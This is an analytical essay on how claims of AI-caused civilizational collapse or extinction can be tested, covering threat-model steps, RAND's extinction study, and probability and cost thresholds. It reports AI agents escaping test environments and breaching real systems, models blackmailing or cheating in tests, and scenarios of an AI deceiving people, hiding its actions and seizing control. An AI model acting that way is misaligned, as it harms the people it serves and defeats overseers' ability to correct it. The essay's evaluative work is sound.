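# How to test claims that AI could bring down civilization

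## What is claimed and what could count as evidence

Some researchers, company leaders and campaigners warn that artificial intelligence could cause civilization to collapse, meaning that most of the world would lose the ability to run and restore a complex society. Some go further and say it could kill everyone. Other experts think the evidence falls far short of supporting these warnings. Nobody can test them by deliberately causing a catastrophe, so researchers have to test the claims they depend on: what AI systems can do, how much they add to what people could do without them, how they behave without supervision, and whether the harm could spread and last.

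On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems act as people intend (alignment), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's chief technology officer, called this kind of thinking a "doom loop", and the AI researcher Gary Marcus said he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, as The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* recounts. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by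 2030*, found the post vague, with no proof and no specific example that a regulator could act on. The post drew 150 million views, but its popularity is not evidence for its claim. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar warnings since 2023 that preceded it, and noted that repetition can make a belief seem more plausible whether or not it is true.

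Hubinger's post is good evidence of what Hubinger believes, but weaker evidence that the belief is true. It probably still has some value as evidence, since staff at these companies see models that the public hasn't seen. Axios credited insiders with this access but still judged the warnings impossible to validate, because nobody had named a step that an outsider could check.

### Outcomes that "doom" runs together

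Part of the quarrel was about words. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing centre, warned of an irreversible loss of control after which most people could die. Marcus was answering a claim about killing everyone. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some people and the fall of civilization or the loss of human control over society to others. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made the same complaint about "existential risk". He thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, are worth debating. Evidence for such disasters would not by itself change his mind about extinction.

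*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) is the fullest attempt to distinguish the outcomes. It defines irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment and extinction separately and argues that each needs its own proof. Two less severe outcomes belong below these three.

The claim that AI could cause a disaster with thousands of deaths needs the least evidence. Someone has to show that a system can commit or enable a harmful act, that a person or the system itself might carry it out, and that the defences in one place could fail once. Single disasters have killed thousands of people before, so it takes little argument to show that the death toll could be that high.

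A claim that AI could cause a recoverable global catastrophe also requires evidence that the harm would cross borders and spread faster than people could contain it. For example, proof that an attacker could black out one region would not be enough without evidence that distant grids share the same weakness, or that repair crews could not keep up.

Anyone claiming that a collapse would be irreversible must also explain why the survivors could never rebuild. Sienicki and Sienicki define recovery as regaining enough capacity for a viable human future, which does not require restoring today's institutions or technology. Two catastrophes could kill the same number of people but leave completely different prospects for recovery, if one left knowledge and coordination intact and the other destroyed them. A long delay does not prove permanence either, since a society that has failed to recover after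 a century may recover in the next.

Extinction means that no humans remain alive, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not qualify if anyone survived. People live scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that destroyed every global institution would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. The claims here are ordered by how much proof they require, from least to most. Events need not follow that order, since extinction could in principle occur without a separate stage of collapse.

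Permanent disempowerment falls outside this scale, because humans might stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any real influence over where civilization goes. Sienicki and Sienicki sketch one route, in which institutions hand decision after decision to automated systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people no longer have the means to take the decisions back. There may be no death toll and no identifiable date. To support the claim, evidence must show that people would permanently lose the right to overrule the systems, the option of replacing them, and the institutions that could change the arrangement. Heavy delegation alone doesn't show this, because people who delegate often keep all three.

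Sienicki and Sienicki add two parts to get the total risk. The first is the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it ends in one of the three permanent outcomes. The second is the chance of reaching a permanent outcome without such a catastrophe. An assessor who looks only for disasters treats the second part as zero, often without saying so.

### Why no one can test the outcome itself

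AI has never ended a civilization, so we can't calculate a rate from past cases, as engineers do with crashes per million flights. An experiment that risked ending one would be intolerable. A smaller experiment would not settle the question, because recovery from a local failure is weak evidence about recovery from a global one, and no finite period of observation can show that a loss is permanent.

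The systems at issue also may not exist yet. Hubinger was worried about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and said Anthropic had no plan for aligning it. Tests on present models bear on that worry only through an argument about how those models resemble later ones. Test results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey guided by more than 100 experts, reported that AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour but failed on longer ones. By September the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was describing agents that ran for days without supervision and broke into real computer systems.

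Some critics think this leaves the claim outside science. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI built with current methods would acquire alien preferences and, once powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect. The reviewers asked for a theory that makes predictions about earlier, weaker systems, and said that one that covers only future systems cannot be shown wrong. Readers replied that a logical argument is evidence too, and that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. A sound argument can show that a danger is possible and worth looking for, but not how likely it is. And the more behaviours a theory says will appear only later, the less anyone can learn by looking at current systems.

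The same exchange contains a good example of evidence that doesn't settle anything. Yudkowsky and Soares cited cases in which models had resorted to blackmail in tests or cheated on coding tasks, and read them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues saw very human conduct in the same cases. If both theories predict blackmail, observing it doesn't help us decide between them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this a general rule for safety tests, saying that a result's value as evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Even a spectacular failure should barely change anyone's view if it was likely under both.

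No experiment can answer whether AI could bring down civilization, so Sienicki and Sienicki replace that question with narrower ones. How often do overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time to act? How often does intervention work after detection? How often do essential services recover after a specified disruption? Each of these rates could be measured for a stated system and period.

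### Six terms

Testing has its own vocabulary, and several of the words have looser everyday meanings. The examples here are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system would reliably succeed at if it tried, with suitable tools and prompting | A model breaks into a practice server in nine attempts out of ten |
| Propensity | How readily a system uses a capability in a given way when it has the chance | The same model, asked only to fix a bug, breaks into the server to get a password |
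| Uplift | How much better people do a task with an AI system than with the best other help, such as the internet alone | Twelve of twenty students finish a laboratory task with a model, nine of twenty with a search engine |
| Elicitation | The effort testers put into getting a system's best performance | Testers give the model a code editor and fifty attempts instead of one |
| Red teaming | Testers act as adversaries to see what harmful help or behaviour they can obtain | A tester presents a request for a poison recipe as research for a novel |
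| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that keep a capability from harmful use | A filter blocks the recipe before the tester sees it |

The difference between capability and propensity is clearest in claims about loss of control, where AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot reliably stop or correct them. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system that is able to escape control, tends to use that ability, and operates in a setting that gives it the access and permissions to do damage. In misuse, a person supplies the intent, so the questions are whether the system has the capability and whether the safeguards work.

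The meaning of a poor score depends on how hard testers tried to elicit the model's abilities. If they gave it one attempt and no tools, it may have failed more because of their limited effort than because it lacked the ability.

Uplift is the hardest of the six to define. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because the word implies improvement, which a trial may not find. Uplift is also easy to confuse with capability. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, reserve "capability evaluation" for tests of what a system can and cannot do, and exclude studies of how its help affects human subjects. A model could pass every capability test and still be of little use to a novice who does not know what to ask it. The size of the uplift also depends on what the model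 is compared with. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds beyond existing models and other technologies. By that measure, a model that helps people far more than a search engine does may add almost nothing if a rival model already gives the same help.

### Kinds of evidence, from the most distant to the nearest

People on both sides of the dispute cite very different things as evidence. Six kinds come up repeatedly, and some bear on the claim more directly than others.

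1. Arguments and scenarios can show that a path to catastrophe hangs together and which of its steps need testing. The case for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI until people lose track, is of this kind. Lambert accepts that AI tools already assist research and disputes the next step, because he expects human bottlenecks and the models' uneven abilities to slow the loop. That disagreement at least points to something measurable.

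2. Knowledge tests, sets of questions with known answers, can show that a model holds information a harmful project would need. They are cheap and easy to repeat on each new model, which is why *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on standardised tests as its main indicator, while conceding that red teaming and uplift studies are more comprehensive. A high score leaves open whether the model can plan, use tools or carry a task through.

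3. Red-team outputs can show that a determined person is able to get harmful material or behaviour out of a system despite its safeguards. The exercise usually stops there. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that such exercises end as soon as the harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely measure what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. Clean results have limits too: Kaur audited eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms and several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

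4. Trials with people can show whether access to a model makes people better at a task than they would be without it. This is the first kind of evidence that measures a difference in what humans can do. For obvious reasons the task is a stand-in for the dangerous one, and the volunteers are stand-ins for attackers.

5. Simulated attacks can show whether a system is able to complete a whole chain of steps by itself, recovering from its mistakes along the way. How far the result carries over depends on how closely the practice target resembles a defended one.

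6. Real incidents can show that something happened outside the laboratory, against real defences. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported for the Associated Press.

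Newport, who doubts that AI agents like those behind the summer's attacks can become an existential risk, argues that the attacks came from a narrow class of system: agents with hacking tools, a model stripped of its usual refusals, few limits on their actions and no human watching. He contrasts these with the ordinary coding agents in OpenAI's scan of tens of millions of records, which found no high-severity incidents. His argument limits how far the break-ins generalise to the AI that most people use. It gives less reassurance about the companies, because they chose those conditions themselves, and Newport still expects serious harm from such agents. Unauthorised access to a handful of computer systems is evidence about the first steps towards a disaster, but separate evidence is needed on whether such harm could spread worldwide or outlast every attempt at recovery.

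## Breaking the claim into steps that can be tested

A threat model turns the claim that AI could end civilization into a specific account of who or what would cause the harm, by which steps, and against which defences. Once the steps are written down, people who disagree about the outcome can often find the particular step they disagree about, and sometimes they can test it.

### Seven steps, each of which can fail

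Sienicki and Sienicki call their version of this the pathway-and-barrier approach, which describes a catastrophe as a chain: a hazardous process involving AI has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread widely, attempts to intervene fail, civilization suffers a catastrophe, and recovery fails. For each link, an assessor asks what could cause it and what could prevent it. Evidence for one link doesn't automatically support the next. The start of the chain needs dividing further, because a system can do nothing without the capability to act and some access to the world, whether through software tools, permissions or people who follow its advice. Someone or something also has to start the process, which brings the total to seven steps.

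The table applies them to an invented threat model, in which an extremist group uses an AI agent to disable electricity grids on several continents and societies never recover.

| Step | What the threat model needs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A group wants this outcome and would use AI to pursue it | Groups with such aims turn out to be very rare, or use AI only for other purposes |
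| Capability | An AI system can do the technical work reliably | The system keeps failing on realistic practice targets, even when testers work hard to get its best performance |
| Access | The group can obtain the system, and the system can reach the grid's controls | Developers give capable versions only to vetted users, or the controls sit on networks that no outsider can reach |
| Real-world effect | A break-in leads to a loss of power | In drills, operators switch to manual control and keep the power on |
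| Spread | The failure reaches distant grids | Those grids run on different equipment, and earlier failures stopped at regional borders |
| Failure of intervention | Defenders cannot stop it in time | In exercises, defenders find the attack and isolate it before it spreads |
| Failure of recovery | Societies can never rebuild enough to function | Regions restore essential services after long blackouts, using only supplies and skills that a global failure would leave intact |

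Each of these observations applies to a specific system, place and period. A model that fails on practice targets this year may succeed next year, so a barrier that depends on the model's weakness needs regular retesting. Barriers built into the grid's design could last longer.

The actor step depends largely on how terrorists adopt technology. *Dark Speculation* (2025) recounts an argument from the writer Holden Karnofsky that very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, but AI could give the skills to those who already have the intent. If so, a barrier that has protected the world for decades could weaken without anyone becoming more malicious. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* is more doubtful, arguing that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and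 easy to adapt, and that many anticipated threats rest on worst-case speculation, with little evidence of actual use. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects propaganda and recruitment to be among the most important uses, with effects that build gradually. Yet Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram has already integrated AI into combat and daily operations.

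These findings conflict less than they seem to. A chatbot is cheap, accessible and easy to adapt, so terrorists who prefer simple tools may still take up AI before long. But while Boko Haram's use of AI shows that an armed group will adopt it, it is very weak evidence about whether any group wants civilization to collapse. A group that hopes to govern territory has reasons not to want that.

Capability and access are easily confused. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same model can pose very different risks in an isolated test environment and in a service with tools and passwords. They therefore recommend assessing the whole deployed system, including the software that carries out the model's actions, its memory and its credentials. For example, an agent with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records directly, but it could still mislead a person who can. The evidence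 on access became much stronger in 2026. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year. Anyone using those breaches to support the grid scenario would still have to show that an intruder could cut the power.

If the actor is the AI system itself rather than a human attacker, the first step in the chain depends on the system's propensity to cause harm. Permanent disempowerment needs a separate chain, which Sienicki and Sienicki trace from delegation to the point where it can no longer be reversed. If a government that relied heavily on an AI system overruled it, replaced it and kept working, that would be evidence against the last step.

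A barrier that holds at one essential step stops only the scenario that depends on that step. Protecting every power grid, for example, does nothing to prevent an engineered pandemic.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined the most extreme version of the claim, that AI could cause human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as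 extinction.

The first of the three routes the RAND team examined was nuclear war. Vermeer writes that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. The warheads could not target everyone directly or irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three ways the RAND team thought AI might cause nuclear weapons to be used: a government could make it part of the decision process, it could deceive the people who decide, or it could gain unauthorised control. RAND found no plausible way for AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction by this route.

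The RAND team found pathogens harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone they reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would have to find another way to kill them. By then the people who run power stations and data centres would be dead or dying, and The Sociable quotes RAND as saying that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. Vermeer's article calls a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, but the report is more guarded. The Sociable quotes it as saying that the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

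The third route was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move elsewhere, including to the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. An AI would have to organise production on that scale while evading international monitoring. This route came closest to refuting RAND's hypothesis. RAND called it a true extinction threat and a potential falsification, but said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

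From the three routes the team derived four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. They also considered combinations of methods, in which one might kill people another had missed, and noted that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Overall, they found extinction by these routes implausible unless someone or something deliberately sought it, and thought the constraints would be formidable even then. Vermeer nevertheless thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

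RAND's hypothesis has a large advantage over most statements on either side of this dispute because it can be refuted. One convincing scenario would refute it, but three unconvincing ones would not confirm it, because they leave every other route unexamined. The word "conclusively" makes refutation difficult, since a critic can nearly always find something uncertain in a scenario about the future. The study is strongest on the obstacles to extinction, and anyone who proposes a route now has to explain how an AI would deal with isolated survivors and run without human help.

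RAND's analysis is much less informative about collapse than about extinction. Vermeer says that a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic, and RAND rejects it only as a means of killing everybody. Civilization could collapse without anyone hunting down survivors, and even if the AI stopped working too. The collapse also doesn't require an AI with the goal of extinction, since a government might start the war after believing false information. Somebody who cites RAND against the claim that AI could bring down civilization is therefore answering the stronger claim that AI could kill everybody.

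### The reply that control comes first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on threats to human survival, replied that RAND had looked at the wrong step. It argued that those who take power by force seldom kill more people than they need to make resistance seem pointless. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 led the Netherlands to surrender after killing about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of 9 million. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate people's beliefs or hire them. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The group also asked why an AI far more intelligent than RAND's researchers would limit itself to the three methods they had thought of.

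Unlimited time weakens some of RAND's obstacles. An AI whose control was secure would no longer have to hide, and it could have people build the machines that would later replace them. It would still need a reason to cause extinction. The argument also assumes control would last, which is a larger problem. The Dutch surrendered to an invading army that already had soldiers in the country, and the occupiers relied on Dutch officials to help run it. Five years later the Allied armies had driven the occupiers out. Rotterdam shows how few deaths it can take to make a country give in, but not that the resulting control would be irreversible.

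The group concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove it. One reader objected that the group had changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction. That objection is fair to RAND, but most people who worry about AI are not worried only about direct extermination. If an AI took control and people could never regain it, they would be permanently disempowered, whether or not extinction followed.

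The reply identifies an earlier step that is easier to study, though it doesn't show that extinction is likely. Researchers use tests of AI acting on its own to check whether today's systems evade oversight, resist correction or acquire access that nobody gave them, but they can't test what an AI would do with a billion years of power. Evidence that people can reliably take back control would count against the Observatory's route, just as evidence that isolated communities would survive counts against RAND's pandemic scenario.

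### What the steps add up to

Suppose a threat model has five steps, each with a 50% chance of happening. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic, since, as Axios noted, there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of the others, the chance that all five happen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%.

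The steps in a real threat model are rarely independent. For example, one underlying ability, such as planning far ahead and adapting when something goes wrong, might decide all five. A system with that ability would get through every step, and a system without it would fail at every step. If there is a 50% chance that the system has the ability, each step has a 50% chance of success, and so does the whole chain. That is about sixteen times the 3% chance calculated by treating the steps as independent, even though the estimate for each step is the same.

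Most cases lie in between. Suppose each step has a 90% chance if the system has the ability and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The average for each step is still 50%, but the chance of all five is now about 30%, nearly all of it from the case in which the system has the ability.

One rule works in all three cases. Multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given that the first has happened, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on:

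P(all steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Sienicki and Sienicki use the same rule when they multiply the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that it turns out to be permanent. They don't have to assume independence, because the second probability takes the catastrophe as given. They also warn against multiplying the separate chances of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment to get the chance of avoiding all three. The same failure could cause more than one of these outcomes.

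Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability. A fast-spreading attack may provoke a much stronger response than a slow one, so success at the spreading step could make the attack easier to stop. However its steps depend on each other, a chain can never be more likely than its least likely step. If good evidence puts one step at 1%, the whole chain has at most a 1% chance. An assessor with limited time should therefore look for the step where strong evidence of a low probability is easiest to get.

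Alternative routes raise the total probability. Three independent routes, each with a 3% chance, give a total of about 9%, and ten give about 26%. If the routes all depend on the same ability and would succeed or fail together, the total stays at 3% however many there are. A shared cause makes each chain more likely than simple multiplication suggests, but it also makes extra routes add less. Scenarios can also overlap, so an assessor has to avoid counting a cyberattack that starts a nuclear war as both a cyber route and a nuclear one.

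Repeated attempts matter for the same reason. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, give a 46% chance that at least one succeeds. A percentage is nearly impossible to interpret without a number of attempts or a time period.

A sceptic can use a long chain of steps to make a danger look smaller than it is. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, even though every step is likely. That answer is correct if each 80% assumes the earlier steps have already happened, but often it doesn't. People tend to judge the ninth step as if an ordinary AI system were attempting it in an ordinary world, when any system that had got through the first eight would be extraordinary. They may also define a step too narrowly, ignoring that an attacker who fails to get into one network can try another. One check is to merge two neighbouring steps and estimate them as one. If the total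 changes much, something was wrong with the original figures.

Vivid stories make events seem more likely than they are. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture, but it is also one more thing that has to be true, so the probability can only fall or stay the same. Psychologists call the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it the conjunction fallacy. For example, a named group using AI to attack a named city on a winter night is less likely than "a terrorist group uses AI in an attack", but many readers will find the detailed version more convincing.

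*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) describes how such stories can come to be treated as evidence. In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, which they expected within six to twelve months. The most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet or even power and water. Lawson argues that American cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years, and that news media treat the scenario itself as a sign of the threat because serious people are worried about it. The rehearsals show that the companies think the scenario is worth preparing for, and they may have private reasons, but rehearsing an attack provides no evidence about whether an attacker could carry it out. However, most of the false alarms of those thirty years came before AI agents could break into real systems, so that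 record is only a rough guide to the new danger.

*Dark Speculation* offers a partial remedy, which is to keep the people who write catastrophe scenarios independent of those who assign the probabilities. The writers can then imagine freely without having to justify a probability, and the estimators have no scenario of their own to defend. This would not help much if both groups shared a false assumption about what AI can do.

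### Predictions that can turn out wrong

The forecast that Lawson criticises has one merit, its deadline. If no such attack has occurred by October 2027, the forecast will have been wrong.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which appeared in the same month, is a more careful attempt. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Antonia Juelich and others imagine that a disaster has already happened and ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. The paper ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

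Such predictions are useful because somebody could check them afterwards. Casper told Pazzanese that a terrorist attack counts as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage, and some laws on advanced AI use similar thresholds. Without a threshold, one side could call any small incident the predicted disaster while the other dismissed every incident as too small. Investigators would also have to agree on what "AI-enabled" means. For example, an attack should not count if the attacker used a chatbot only to translate a leaflet.

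In the same interview, Casper made two predictions. The harm is likely to be biological, chemical or cyber, the areas that AI companies and government institutes already watch. The model involved will probably be either an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run, or a closed one with poor safeguards. A bombing planned with AI that killed sixty people would count against the first prediction. The second is harder to test because it rules out only a closed model with good safeguards, and almost everyone will say a model's safeguards were poor once terrorists have used it in an attack. This prediction can fail only if someone grades the safeguards of the leading models before an attack.

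Predictions about how an attack would happen also leave open whether one will happen. If there is never an attack, nobody can score them. If all nine come true, the authors will have shown that they understood the route, but not that the attack was likely. Because there will be only one "first" event, a prediction qualified with "probably" could turn out wrong without having been a bad prediction. Scoring all nine together would be fairer than judging the paper on any one of them.

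An attack that killed 50 people would be evidence mostly about the first four steps of the chain, from the actor to the real-world effect. People who think AI could bring down civilization could write similar predictions for the other three steps. For example, they might predict that the first AI-enabled attack to black out a whole country will black out at least two more countries before defenders contain it, and that most of the affected area will still be without power a month later.

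## Setting the standard of proof before the test

Even a good test settles little if people decide what its result means only after seeing it. Someone who expected trouble can call a partial failure a near miss, while someone who didn't can say the test was unrealistic. Both may have a point, because every test has flaws, but people search hardest for flaws in results they dislike.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published after 2000, when researchers had to register in advance the outcome by which they would judge the treatment, only 2 did. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop, but it is what one would expect if earlier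 researchers had picked among outcomes after seeing the results.

Someone testing an AI system can write down beforehand what action each result will lead to. For example, a company might commit to restricting a model if it breaks into at least five of twenty practice networks, releasing it if it breaks into one or none, and testing further if the number falls in between. These numbers are invented, and critics could object to them, but they would have to object before knowing which side the result will help.

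AI companies publish thresholds, but they can change them. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI disclosed this in advance, but such a rule could let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. Scientists have not agreed on a standard either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) still lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the problems researchers need to solve.

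### Believing a claim and acting on it

People often act sensibly on things they don't believe. For example, families insure their houses without expecting a fire. Police need less evidence to search a house than a jury needs to convict its owner, because a mistaken search does less harm than a mistaken conviction.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for taking precautions against a catastrophe. If the catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L, the expected loss is p × L. A precaution that removes a share r of this saves p × r × L on average. If it costs C, it is worth taking when p × r × L is greater than C, which means when

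p > C / (r × L)

Suppose $1 billion would halve the risk of a $10 trillion loss. The threshold is $1 billion ÷ (0.5 × $10 trillion), or 0.02%, which is 1 in 5,000. Somebody who was 99% sure that the catastrophe would never happen should still pay. The threshold changes a great deal with the cost of the precaution and how well it works:

| Cost of the precaution | Share of the risk it removes | Possible loss | Probability above which it is worth taking |
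|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 50% | $10 trillion | 0.02% |
| $1 billion | 5% | $10 trillion | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 50% | $10 trillion | 20% |

Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore support both billion-dollar precautions and oppose the trillion-dollar one. We would learn very little about which policies that person should support by asking whether they "believe" in the danger. Most of the public argument is about p, but overestimating r by a factor of ten distorts the decision just as badly.

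The threshold also depends on whose losses count. A company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than that, however much damage it does to others. If it considered only its own losses, its threshold for the $1 billion precaution that halves the risk would be 0.2%, ten times the threshold for the world. A company that calculated correctly on this basis could still take far too few precautions.

### When the loss has no limit

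As L grows, the formula's threshold shrinks, and if L is infinite, any precaution with any chance of helping seems worth taking, however much it costs. Some philosophers treat extinction as an almost boundless loss because it would end all present lives and prevent all future ones. Critics object that reasoning that can justify anything can't guide action. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an unarmed mugger who gets Blaise Pascal's wallet by promising him an astronomical reward the next day.

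The problem arises even when the losses are finite. If a life is worth $10 million, a little less than US regulators assume, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Spending $1 trillion to halve the risk of extinction would then be worthwhile if that risk were above 1 in 40,000. Some critics deny that anyone can put a meaningful probability on extinction, but a sceptic who accepts the calculation must do more than say that extinction is very unlikely.

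Precautions carry risks too. Stopping the more careful developers might give careless ones the lead, or delay a defence against the next pandemic. Suppose the $1 billion precaution also adds a 0.01% chance of a different $10 trillion loss. Its expected cost is then $2 billion, and its threshold doubles to 0.04%. If both possible losses are extinction, their size cancels out, and the precaution should be judged by whether it lowers the total probability of extinction.

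Anyone who proposes a precaution should also have to show a mechanism, meaning a route to the catastrophe and a reason to think the precaution would block it. It is equally easy to imagine that releasing a new model or banning it will end the world. Without a mechanism, nobody has grounds for giving one story more weight than the other, or for estimating r.

When the answer is still unclear, it makes sense to start with cheap, reversible steps such as testing, incident reporting and gradual release. Developers lose some money and a few weeks if a government requires tests that turn out to be unnecessary, but a company that publishes the weights of a model that turns out to be dangerous can never recall the copies. Cheap, reversible steps also tend to produce evidence that improves the next decision. But they are a poor substitute for stronger measures if the harm could arrive before the evidence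 does.

### How far a result should move belief

Kaur's rule is that evidence matters only if it is more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival. To put numbers on this, suppose that 100 of 1,000 new models are dangerous. For simplicity, a model counts as dangerous if it would cause the $10 trillion loss unless somebody intervened. Before any test, a particular model has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

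Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous. If testers use a loose test that 90% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones fail, 90 dangerous models and 540 harmless ones will fail it. A model that fails therefore has about a 14% chance of being dangerous. If they use a strict test that 80% of dangerous models and only 5% of harmless ones fail, 80 dangerous models and 45 harmless ones will fail it, and a model that fails has a 64% chance of being dangerous. The strict test misses more dangerous models, but failing it is much stronger evidence of danger because harmless models rarely fail it.

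A pass on the loose test lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.7%, because 10 dangerous models and 360 harmless ones pass. A pass on the strict test lowers it to 2.3%, which is hardly any better. So a pass can be quite good evidence that a model is harmless even when a fail is almost no evidence that it is dangerous. Both figures assume that dangerous models don't behave well just because they recognise the test. If they did, more of them would pass, and a pass would be less reassuring.

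Weak evidence can add up if the results are independent. Two independent failures on tests as loose as this one would raise the probability from 10% to 20%, and six would raise it to 56%. Six failures on reworded versions of the same scenario aren't independent, so as evidence they are closer to one failure than to six.

Estimating the percentages is the hard part. Testers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the test on systems that nobody thinks are dangerous. Finding out how often a dangerous system would fail the test is harder because nobody has a collection of dangerous systems, although researchers can deliberately train models to misbehave. Even when the percentages are partly guesses, writing them down before the test stops people from choosing them to fit the result.

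An assessor can compare these probabilities with the action threshold to decide whether a test is worth running. The trillion-dollar precaution has a threshold of 20%, so it isn't worth taking at 10%. Failing the strict test would raise the probability enough to justify it, but failing the loose test would not. The precaution that halves the risk for $1 billion has a threshold of 0.02%. Neither test could bring the probability that low, so the company should take that precaution without needing a test to decide.

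### The dispute over evidence-based policy

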